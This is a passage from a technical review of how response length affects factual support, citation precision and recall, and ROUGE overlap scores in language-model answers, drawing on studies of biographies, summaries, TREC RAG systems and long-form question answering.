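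In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word answers in both sets are five times as long as the 100-word answers but contain more than eight times as many unconfirmed claims.

On the same assumption, the support rate for the second hundred words of a biography is (200 × 92.2% − 100 × 94.5%)/100, or about 90%.

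| Part of the biography | Precision up to this point | Precision of this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Next 100 words | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Next 300 words | 90.5% | 89.4% |

Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come early in the answer. After the first hundred words, the error rate of new text roughly doubles, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes. Average accuracy keeps falling because the more accurate opening makes up less and less of the answer. For the other subjects, the last 400 words are 96.6% accurate.

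Zhao and colleagues also found that support fell after the first sentence in one set of biographies. They confirmed 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. An opening sentence tends to give a name, a profession and a date of birth, which are probably the easiest facts to get right.

The model wrote each answer from scratch, so the marginal rate also reflects changes to material already in the shorter answer. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the date he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The 200-word version gives 2009, which the researchers mark as wrong. The 2009 date replaced one already in the shorter biography, though the researchers present it as a speculative detail that came with the extra length.

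### Error propagation

Support may fall partly because errors lead to more errors. A language model writes each word based on everything before it, so it might follow a false statement with others that fit it. A longer answer would give such errors more room to accumulate.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in two ways, starting with the correlations between claims in the same biography. They gave each claim a value x of 1 if it was an error and 0 otherwise, and calculated

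r_k = [ sum over t of (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄) ] / [ sum over t of (x_t − x̄)² ]

where k is the distance between two claims and x̄ is the biography's error rate. For GPT-4o, as the previous section mentioned, r was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that. It was also about 0.1 for neighbouring claims by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Even these values may overstate propagation, since neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and one mistake can make several of them false.

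The researchers then made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. For Harrison Ford, they changed the date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that early errors cause later ones, but a wrong birth date constrains little of what follows. Opening with the wrong profession would be a harder test.

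Some older models seem to go wrong more abruptly. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies and looked for the point in each that best separated correct claims from incorrect ones. Their "semantic drift" score averages the share of claims that are correct before that point and the share that are incorrect after it. The biographies' average score was 0.78. Claims in random order would also tend to score above 0.5, because the score uses whichever point fits best. The researchers compared each biography with random reorderings of its claims and found a statistically significant separation in more than 40% of the biographies.

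Cutting every biography at its drift point would raise precision from 44.6% to 81.7%, but it would keep only 42% of the correct claims and require knowing in advance which claims are correct. A practical alternative is to stop generating when a new sentence differs too much from what the model writes in other attempts at the same biography. At its most lenient setting, this method reached 64.8% precision and kept 58% of the correct claims.

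A switch from mostly right to mostly wrong would normally produce positive correlations between claims far apart, but Zhao and colleagues found none. Both studies include a version of GPT-3.5, which had a drift score of 0.79 but near-zero correlations beyond neighbouring claims. Part of the drift score probably comes from choosing the best split. Even real drift doesn't have to come from propagation, because a model that starts with the facts it is most likely to get right would produce the same order.

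### Long context

A model may also become less accurate as the text it has to keep track of grows. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life, and they varied its length from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in 200 words.

The length of the first section made almost no difference to the precision of the career section. When early life came first and grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When personal life came first and grew from about 150 to 450 words, it went from 92.49% to 92.79%. This seems to rule out long context as the reason a 500-word biography is less accurate than a 100-word one, but it is weak evidence about reports of several thousand words.

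### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour an explanation they call "facts exhaustion": the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, then draws on less reliable knowledge when it has to write more about the same subject.

They tested it by keeping each answer at 400 words and changing how many of those words went to each topic. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about their career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each spent 200 words on early life and 200 on career, with the order swapped in the second. Both conditions produced 800 words per person, half on each topic. Across three pairs of topics, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when each answer covered two topics.

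The next table has the pairs with the smallest and largest gaps. The last column is the marginal rate for going from 200 to 400 words on a topic, again assuming that the number of claims grows with the number of words.

| Topics | 400 words per topic | 200 words per topic | Second 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life, career | 86.0% | 88.3% | 83.8% |
| Early life, personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% | 79.6% |

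Text added on a single topic is supported noticeably less often than text added to a general biography, where the rate is 89% to 90%. This is possibly because a general biography can move on to new topics as it grows, which would also explain why the support rate for its added text levels off.

The experiment shows that precision depends on how much the model writes about one topic, and that the total length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that the model has run out of knowledge. GPT-4o might know more about a person's childhood and still write plausible generalities. It might also add true details that the checker can't confirm because there is too little evidence for them on the web. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the model's knowledge directly. The experiment also partly repeats their original finding, because the two answers in the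 two-topic condition differ only in order and probably share many of the same facts, which makes the comparison close to one between short and long texts on a single topic.

A more direct test would take the details that appear only in the long answers and ask the model about each one separately. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should do just as badly on the separate questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues ran a similar test, asking small open models for five facts about a topic, either in one question or in five. Both versions asked for the same facts, so the models couldn't stick to the ones they knew best. Fourteen of the 16 models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. At least in small models, then, something besides a lack of knowledge makes longer answers less accurate.

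In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the load on the model grows with the number of requests. But a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the basics, so the later questions could simply be harder. Telling these explanations apart would require accuracy on the separate questions at each position, but the main results break it down only by model.

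Apart from the correlations, all of Zhao and colleagues' results come from one version of GPT-4o, from August 2024. They chose it partly because it follows length instructions well.

### Summaries of a given document

Support can be weaker near the end of a summary, even though the model has the facts in front of it and gaps in its memory should matter less. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries by GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main documents were Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries were meant to be 100 to 200 words, and the long ones up to about 30% of the document's length. For documents of 7,000 tokens, the long summaries averaged 750 to 925 words, well below the 1,400 or more requested. The study excluded summaries that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs.

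They split each summary into atomic claims and used an entailment model to compare every claim with each piece of the document. As in AutoAIS, a claim's score was its highest score against any piece. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the claim scores in each part. The results for long summaries of the 8,000-token articles were as follows.

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
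|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last part has the lowest score for all four models. Llama 3.1 8B also had a weaker ending on research papers from arXiv and PubMed and on US government reports. Mistral's drop at the end is less consistent than the table suggests, since most of its long summaries of shorter articles didn't have one.

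Yang and colleagues write that the problem gets worse in long summaries. Their published scores, averaged over all eight document lengths, are more mixed. The end gap is the average score of the first four parts minus the score of the last part, in hundredths.

| Model | Score, short | Score, long | End gap, short | End gap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
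| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.69 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The gap is wider in long summaries for two models and narrower for the other two. Short summaries also have a weak ending, so the weakness seems to come more from position than from length. The last fifth makes up the same share of a summary at any length, so if it is equally weak at every length, writing more won't change the overall score. The overall score does fall with length for three of the models, though by only about one point for Qwen, and it rises for Mistral.

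### Why the end of a summary might be weaker

One explanation is that all summaries put the main points first and end with minor ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by scoring human-written summaries of news articles. These scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while the scores for Llama's summaries of the same kind of article fell below 0.6.

The researchers think the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In Llama's summaries, the attention weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as those for the first and middle sentences. They interpret this as a sign that the model relied more on what it had already written and less on the document. Mistral, which usually had no drop at the end of long summaries, had similar weights for all three sentences. This evidence is suggestive, but it is a correlation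 based on two models, and there is more earlier output to attend to at the end of a summary than at the start.

The scoring method may also contribute to the drop. Model-written summaries often end with a general statement that combines several parts of the document. Such a sentence can be well supported and still score poorly if the entailment model checks it against only one part of the document at a time. News summaries written by people rarely end this way, so the comparison with them doesn't rule out this explanation.

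For articles of 7,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues cut the end gap from 10.3 to 2.0 by having Llama summarise chunks of about 2,000 tokens and then merge the summaries. Another method, AdaCAD, changes how the model picks each word so as to keep it closer to the document. The average score doesn't distinguish the two methods, since both raised it by the same amount, to 0.77. But AdaCAD widened the gap to 15.8 because the last part didn't improve at all.

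These findings and those of Zhao and colleagues on long context could both hold if support is weakest at the end of a text and the amount of text before it matters little. In the two-section biographies, the career section always came last, so any general weakness at the end would have affected it in every condition, and comparing the conditions wouldn't reveal it. GPT-4o was also writing from memory, so it had no document to drift away from.

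### How much the source has to offer

A model may also run out of facts when it summarizes a document. Yang and colleagues asked for long summaries of about 30% of the document's length, so longer documents got longer summaries. Scores didn't fall consistently as both grew. Between documents of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the average rose from 0.71 to 0.74 for Llama, from 0.76 to 0.77 for Qwen and from 0.81 to 0.85 for Mistral, but fell from 0.72 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4 separately judged whole sentences in Llama's long summaries, the score was 83.3% for the shortest documents and 86.8% for the longest. These results suggest that support depends on an answer's length relative to the amount of source material. That would also explain how plan-based retrieval, by finding more material, can make answers longer and better supported.

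*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the original had more than 600 characters, the new version contained about as many facts. When it had fewer than 200, the new version contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many, depending on the model. One interpretation in the study is that models treat a brief reply as incomplete. Mistral's factual precision was 0.88 on the long replies and 0.65 on the short ones, and every other model except Gemini also did at least 12 points worse on short replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short replies but stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length, so adding to a short source doesn't have to produce unsupported text.

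For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the unsupported parts of 660 summaries by ten models. Some models made more errors on shorter passages, and the researchers noticed that these models often added information that wasn't in the passage. There is no clear pattern between error rates and summary length. The researchers plot the two but draw no conclusion, and note that models differ in how much they write, which makes the comparison difficult. The benchmark isn't a good test of long answers because most of the passages had fewer than 400 words and it contains only cases on which automatic detectors disagreed.

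### Findings of no length effect

Zhao and colleagues cite *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) as finding that longer image descriptions don't contain more errors. The errors are objects that a model mentions but that aren't in the picture. Zhou and colleagues recorded where these objects appeared as a fraction of the description's length, and found that they clustered towards the end of both long and short descriptions. They conclude that writing shorter descriptions doesn't remove the problem.

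Like the finding for summaries, this one is mainly about position. It doesn't compare the number of errors in long and short descriptions, and the short descriptions came from different models. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that, in a test of three models on 500 images, errors became more frequent as descriptions got longer. Based on experiments that altered the images and the accompanying text, the researchers suggest that context may be a deeper cause than length. Because these descriptions are of images, they provide at best indirect evidence about answers based on written sources.

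The drift study is a better example of a null result on text. Spataru and colleagues found no correlation between a biography's length and its drift score. However, that score measures how clearly the correct claims are separated from the incorrect ones, not how many are incorrect.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the controlled experiment on a 2026 model. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 230 real financial requests, and quality scores fell from 89.4 on direct retrieval to 79.2 on the most complex tasks. Complex tasks probably need longer answers, but the drop can't be attributed to length because these tasks are also harder and the score covers reasoning and completeness as well as factual errors.

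*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* held the retrieved text and the writing model constant, and used GPT-5.1 to judge 50 answers in each style. The advantage of concise answers over verbose ones, mentioned in the previous section, reversed after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment estimates how the styles would compare if their answers were equally long. Concise answers are rarely as long as verbose ones, so the estimate relies heavily on extrapolation and isn't evidence that asking for more words improves support.

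## How citation scores respond to added sentences

A sentence usually counts as supported if at least one of the documents supports it. Citation scores are stricter because the answer also has to cite the right document. An added sentence can therefore lower these scores even when one of the documents supports it.

### Citation precision and citation recall

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that has included a track for cited answers since 2024. As Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, judges compare each sentence with a passage it cites and score it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Citation precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of citations. Citation recall is the same sum divided by the number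 of sentences, so a sentence without a citation counts as zero.

Their example answer has three sentences. One passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Partial support counts as 0.5 and full support as 1, for a total of 1.5. Precision is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The next table shows what happens when a fourth sentence is added.

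| Fourth sentence | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answer) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No citation | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Citation that gives no support | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Citation that gives partial support | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Citation that gives full support | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Adding a sentence without a citation lowers recall. Adding one with a citation that doesn't support it lowers recall by the same amount and also lowers precision, so a system with low confidence in its evidence scores better by leaving the sentence uncited.

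In general, adding a sentence with one citation raises a score if the sentence's weight is above the current score and lowers it if the weight is below. A partially supported sentence has a weight of 0.5, so it can move precision and recall in opposite directions. The organisers' own GPT-4o system had a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.401, so one more partially supported sentence would typically have lowered its precision and raised its recall.

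### Sentences without citations

When judges check one citation per sentence, recall equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation, so dividing published recall by precision gives an estimate of that share. These are three of the organisers' systems, as scored by human judges on 22 questions.

| System | Precision | Recall | Sentences per answer | Estimated share with a citation |
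|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.654 | 0.401 | 14.2 | 61% |
| Command R+ | 0.642 | 0.583 | 11.7 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.568 | 0.556 | 7.5 | 98% |

GPT-4o and Command R+ cited about equally well when they cited at all. The gap in recall comes almost entirely from GPT-4o leaving five or six sentences per answer without a citation, compared with about one for Command R+. The longer answers had more uncited sentences here, but two systems from another team cited every sentence even in answers of 13 to 14 sentences.

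The zero rule can be harsh on ordinary writing. The 2025 track kept it, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample answer about sport and society in which 4 of the 13 sentences have no citation. One of these says that racial and gender disparities persist in sport, and the next sentence, also uncited, gives examples. The sentence after that, about the cost of equipment and coaching, ends with a citation. Some readers would take this citation to cover all three sentences, but the first two score zero. Because four sentences are uncited, recall for the answer can't exceed 9/13, or 69%, whatever the documents contain.

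Other evaluations treat uncited sentences differently. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to decide whether each sentence needs a citation and scores only the sentences that do. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. If the sport answer counts as one passage, every sentence in it would have a citation. But that citation may not support the earlier sentences, in which case they count as failed citations instead of missing ones.

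ALCE, an older evaluation method, gives an uncited sentence zero for both precision and recall. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used it to score answers from two small open models and found lower citation scores for shorter sentences. They suggest that the zero rule could be the reason, but they didn't test this by rescoring the answers without it. If they are right, adding short linking sentences to an answer would lower its score even if its factual content were as well supported as before.

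The same study shows how much recall depends on the citations themselves. Qi and colleagues replaced the citations written by one model, Zephyr 7B, with new ones generated by measuring which documents had influenced each word. Recall rose from 24.3% to 46.5% and precision from 41.4% to 44.7%, although the text of the answers did not change.

### Judging only the first citation

Systems in the 2024 track could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, more than the organisers could check, so judges read only the first one. Each cited sentence therefore contributes one weight and one citation. If every sentence has a citation, the number of judged citations equals the number of sentences, so precision and recall are equal. This is why about 20 of the 45 systems have identical precision and recall.

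Under this shortcut, precision can't penalise excessive citation, although Thakur and colleagues say it does. A sentence with one good citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones gets full marks, while a sentence that needs two passages together can get only partial credit.

The effect of length is easier to see where the two scores coincide. A system from the team TREMA-UNH scored 0.777 with an average of 13.5 sentences per answer, and one from WaterlooClarke scored 0.717 with 7.9. If an unsupported sentence counts as one point of missing support and a partially supported one as half a point, multiplying each score's shortfall from 1 by the average length gives about 3.0 points per answer for TREMA-UNH and 2.2 for WaterlooClarke. The longer answers therefore had a better citation score but more missing support. This is only an estimate because it multiplies averages, but the same pattern appears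 in the 14 other questions that people judged, and in GPT-4o's judgments of both sets.

The absolute scores are less certain than the comparison. On the 22 questions, GPT-4o and the NIST judges chose the same label for only 56% of sentences. GPT-4o labeled 18% of sentences "no support", while the judges labeled 35% that way. When another person rechecked a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the NIST judge in 31%, so the human scores may be too low. The systems ranked in a similar order under both sets of labels.

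### Deleting bad citations

A system can raise its precision by checking its own citations and deleting those that fail. In the example, the four-sentence answer with a useless citation has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.38. Deleting that citation brings precision back to 0.75 and leaves recall at 0.38, because the sentence it was attached to scores zero with or without it.

Deleting a citation lowers recall if the citation gave some support. In the original three-sentence answer, deleting the first sentence's citation raises precision from 0.75 to 1 but lowers recall from 0.50 to 0.33. If a sentence has several citations, deleting one can also raise recall. Suppose a sentence's first citation is useless and its second fully supports it. Deleting the first raises the sentence's score from 0 to 1 under TREC's first-citation rule, and from 0.5 to 1 if the citations' scores are averaged.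 A judge who reads all the citations together would give the sentence 1 both before and after the deletion.

Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, describe a system that extracted claims from retrieved documents and turned each into one sentence with up to three citations. It added sentences until the answer was close to 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 mini then checked the citations, and the system deleted those that gave no support and kept those that gave partial support.

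In tests on 22 questions from the previous year, the deletions raised precision from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. Irankhah and colleagues measured recall by averaging over a sentence's citations, so deleting a useless citation beside a good one would have raised recall. Because recall did not change, the result suggests that most of the deleted citations were the only ones their sentences had. If the same model did both the checking and the scoring, some of the gain in precision would follow automatically. Irankhah and colleagues mention relying on a single model as a limitation.

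The submitted answers averaged 996 words and 67.3 sentence-level units. After the check, 1,948 of the 8,003 units (24.3%, or about 16 per answer) had no citation. Official recall for these answers therefore can't exceed 75.7% under the zero rule. Irankhah and colleagues report official results for human preference and coverage of expected facts, but not for citation support.

Deleting citations does not reduce the number of unsupported sentences. A claim that failed the check is still in the answer, and the reader no longer has a link that would reveal the problem. Deleting the uncited units too would cut the average answer to about 51 units and roughly 750 words. This would raise recall to about the level of precision, but it would also remove any true claims among those units. Irankhah and colleagues suggest revising such sentences instead so that they keep a source.

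Changing what the writing model receives can improve both scores. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia in which several models search, take notes and write. On 50 prompts, its precision was 87.6% and its recall 64.5%. Giving the writing model the original snippets instead of the notes raised precision to 94.1% and recall to 69.7%. Telling it "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" raised them to 91.0% and 69.6%. A separate measure of report quality hardly changed.

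### Missing citations and missing evidence

A system can have low citation recall without making things up. Hirsch and colleagues examined reports by three open systems and traced the failed sentences back through each system's notes and searches. They called an error a hallucination if the material the responsible model had received didn't support the sentence. Most other errors were missing or incomplete citations. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes one error per failed sentence.

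| System | Citation recall | Errors that were hallucinations | Sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has half the recall of AI-Q but apparently no more invented content. Its reports sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the source documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached made-up statistics to real sources. The estimates for AI-Q and MS-Agent may be too low because the tracing stops at the first error it finds, so a sentence with a missing citation could also rest on something an earlier model invented. The automatic checker, GPT-5 mini, matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

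### How much text a citation covers

Precision also depends on whether a citation points to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models complete documents split into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions and cited chunks by number. Precision was the share of cited chunks with any relevant content, and recall was whether the chunks cited for a statement together supported it. The researchers combined the two into F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

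Grouping statements by how many sentences they cited gave 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. The smallest chunks never had the highest F1, while chunks of four or eight sentences had the highest in 12 of the 16 combinations. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, F1 for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.39 with two-sentence chunks to 0.77 with eight-sentence chunks. Moving from single sentences to each model's best chunk size changed answer correctness only slightly, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

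Part of this gain probably comes from how the score counts chunks. Suppose a statement cites eight sentences and three are relevant. Precision is 37.5% if the eight are cited separately and 100% if they are cited as one chunk, although the reader gets the same text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency but note that recall, which isn't affected by it, also fell at the largest size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in precision from small to medium chunks comes from the counting.

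The matching could also favour larger chunks. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement using eight-sentence chunks, it nearly always cited a single chunk. With single-sentence chunks, it had to pick out about ten sentences to reach the same total. It did so for only 339 statements, compared with 1,077 for the larger chunks, and statements that need ten separate sentences are probably harder to support.

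Shorter citations are supposed to make checking easier for people, but the study doesn't measure whether they do. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample themselves, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while in blocks of 16 or more sentences they had to search for the relevant part. Precision is comparable only between answers that cite units of similar size. For example, TREC's 2024 passages were ten-sentence windows, whereas DM-Lab's 2026 answers cite whole documents.

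### Long research reports

*Cited but Not Verified* evaluates the citations in research reports by 14 models, using 130 questions. An automatic pipeline opened each link, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The paper calls this last check "Fact Check", but it tests whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
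|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and about 81% or more of the pages were relevant, but support ranged from 39% to 77%. A working link to a relevant page therefore doesn't reliably show that the page supports the claim. Some of the failures may be due to the parser, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, so the cited page has to support all of them. Newer models have replaced most of these 11 and may do better.

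The paper also tested search depth by limiting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches. The share of claims that the cited page supported fell for both models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop is 42 percentage points, while more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant at every depth. The paper's explanation is information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine more easily attaches a fact to the wrong one.

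This seems to conflict with the plan-based experiment, in which a second round of searches improved support, but the two scores measure different things. Godbole and colleagues counted a sentence as supported if anything the system retrieved backed it, whereas here the cited page has to back it. Extra searching could therefore add evidence while making it harder to cite the right page. The two experiments also used very different amounts of searching.

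These results don't isolate the effect of length, because the experiment varied the number of tool calls and the results don't include the length of the reports or the number of claims at each depth. Deeper searches may well have produced longer reports, so the fall could come from the extra sentences, the extra sources or both. Separating these effects would require reports of a fixed length at several search depths, and reports of several lengths from the same search results.

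Longer reports can have as many citations for their length as shorter ones. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked a tool that summarises academic literature ten questions, twice each. The 20 reports ranged from about 1,500 to 3,700 words and averaged roughly three citations per 100 words, with no clear decline in the longer ones. For one question, the first report had 1,792 words and the second had 3,716. Citations rose from 56 to 87, but the number of different papers cited rose only from 22 to 26. The study counted citations without checking whether the cited papers supported the claims.

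## How word-overlap scores respond to length

Word-overlap scores count the words that two texts share. They are easy to compute because, unlike support and citation scores, they don't need a person or a model to decide whether a source backs a sentence. Researchers have used them on summaries and long answers for more than twenty years. Length affects these scores, sometimes enough to change which system looks better.

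### Recall, precision and F1

The best-known overlap scores come from *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004). ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Both compare a candidate text with a reference text. If M is the number of matches, r the number of words (or pairs) in the reference and c the number in the candidate, then

recall = M/r

precision = M/c

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M/(r + c)

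A word that occurs once in the reference can match only once, however often the candidate repeats it.

Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight traffic lanes", which has ten words. The first candidate is "The bridge opened in 1932". The second adds "and has eight lanes", and the third also adds "with a toll for cars and trucks".

| Candidate | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
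|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 80% | 89% | 84% |
| Third | 16 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 62% |

Adding text to the end of an answer can't remove a match, so recall never falls. Precision moves towards the match rate of the added words. F1 rises and then falls as the answer gets longer.

The position of the peak follows from the formula. If a candidate gains d words and k of them match, F1 rises exactly when

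k/d > M/(r + c) = F1/2

New words therefore raise F1 if the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1. The second candidate has an F1 of 84%, so the next seven words needed a match rate above 42% to raise it, and none of them matched. But F1 for long answers and summaries is often between 20% and 45%, so a match rate of 10% to 23% is enough. Common words such as "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches until the candidate has matched every copy of them in the reference.

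ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Here M is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 75%, while "the gunman kill police" shares two and scores 50%. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference.

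Lin's original ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measured only recall. The 2004 Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation of summarisers, in effect used only the recall part of ROUGE-L too. Recall alone rewards extra text, so the organisers cut very short summaries off at 75 characters before scoring them. In 2016, researchers working on headlines switched to F1 because they considered it more balanced, and stopped shortening the summaries.

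### Overlap with a reference and overlap with sources

Papers often use the name "ROUGE" for two different comparisons. One compares an answer with a reference answer, usually written by a person, as a rough measure of whether it has the right content. The other compares an answer with the documents the system retrieved, as a rough measure of copying. The overlap figures given earlier for plan-based retrieval compare answers with retrieved documents.

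Answer length affects overlap with a reference differently from overlap with sources. Reference overlap is usually measured by F1, which peaks at some answer length. Source overlap is usually measured by precision, because no answer should repeat everything in the documents. Precision has no such peak, and rises or falls depending on whether the added words match more or less often than the earlier ones. It also depends on the length of the sources. Adding a document can raise precision but can't lower it, because the answer's words then have more text to match.

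An answer's word-overlap score against human answers can be almost unrelated to how many of its words appear in the retrieved sources. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that retrieved seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question from "Explain Like I'm Five" and then wrote an answer. The system topped the task's public leaderboard. Across its answers, the correlation between ROUGE-L against human answers and the share of words found in the retrieved paragraphs was only 0.09.

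### Cutting and repeating answers

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting each of their system's answers to the same fraction of its original length. They then repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original.

| Share kept | Tokens | ROUGE-L after cutting | ROUGE-L after repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
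| 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Cutting the answers to their first tenth lowered ROUGE-L by 7.0 points, and repeating the shortened text recovered only 0.8, so most of the benefit of length came from new words. The shortened answers still scored 71% as high as the full ones, possibly because the benchmark compares each answer with about twelve human answers and keeps the best match, which lets a short answer match a short human one.

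Repeating a text can raise its ROUGE-L recall because the matching words can come from different copies. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidate "the gunman killed police" has only two words in the right order. Three copies in a row contain all four in the right order, so recall rises from 50% to 100%. Precision falls from 50% to 33%, and F1 stays at 50%.

The researchers think length also helped their system on the leaderboard. Its answers averaged 187 words, compared with 59 for a public demo of another model. When they cut their own answers to 56 tokens, ROUGE-L fell by 2.2 points to 22.2.

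The added words can raise the score without answering the question. On the validation questions, an answer that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, while two earlier retrieval systems scored 16.1 and 18.5. For one question about shielding electronics, a random answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4, and a human answer to the question scored 18.6. Across all the questions, the longest human answer to each scored 21.2 against the other human answers, 3.2 points below the system. But volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time.

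### Headlines and news summaries

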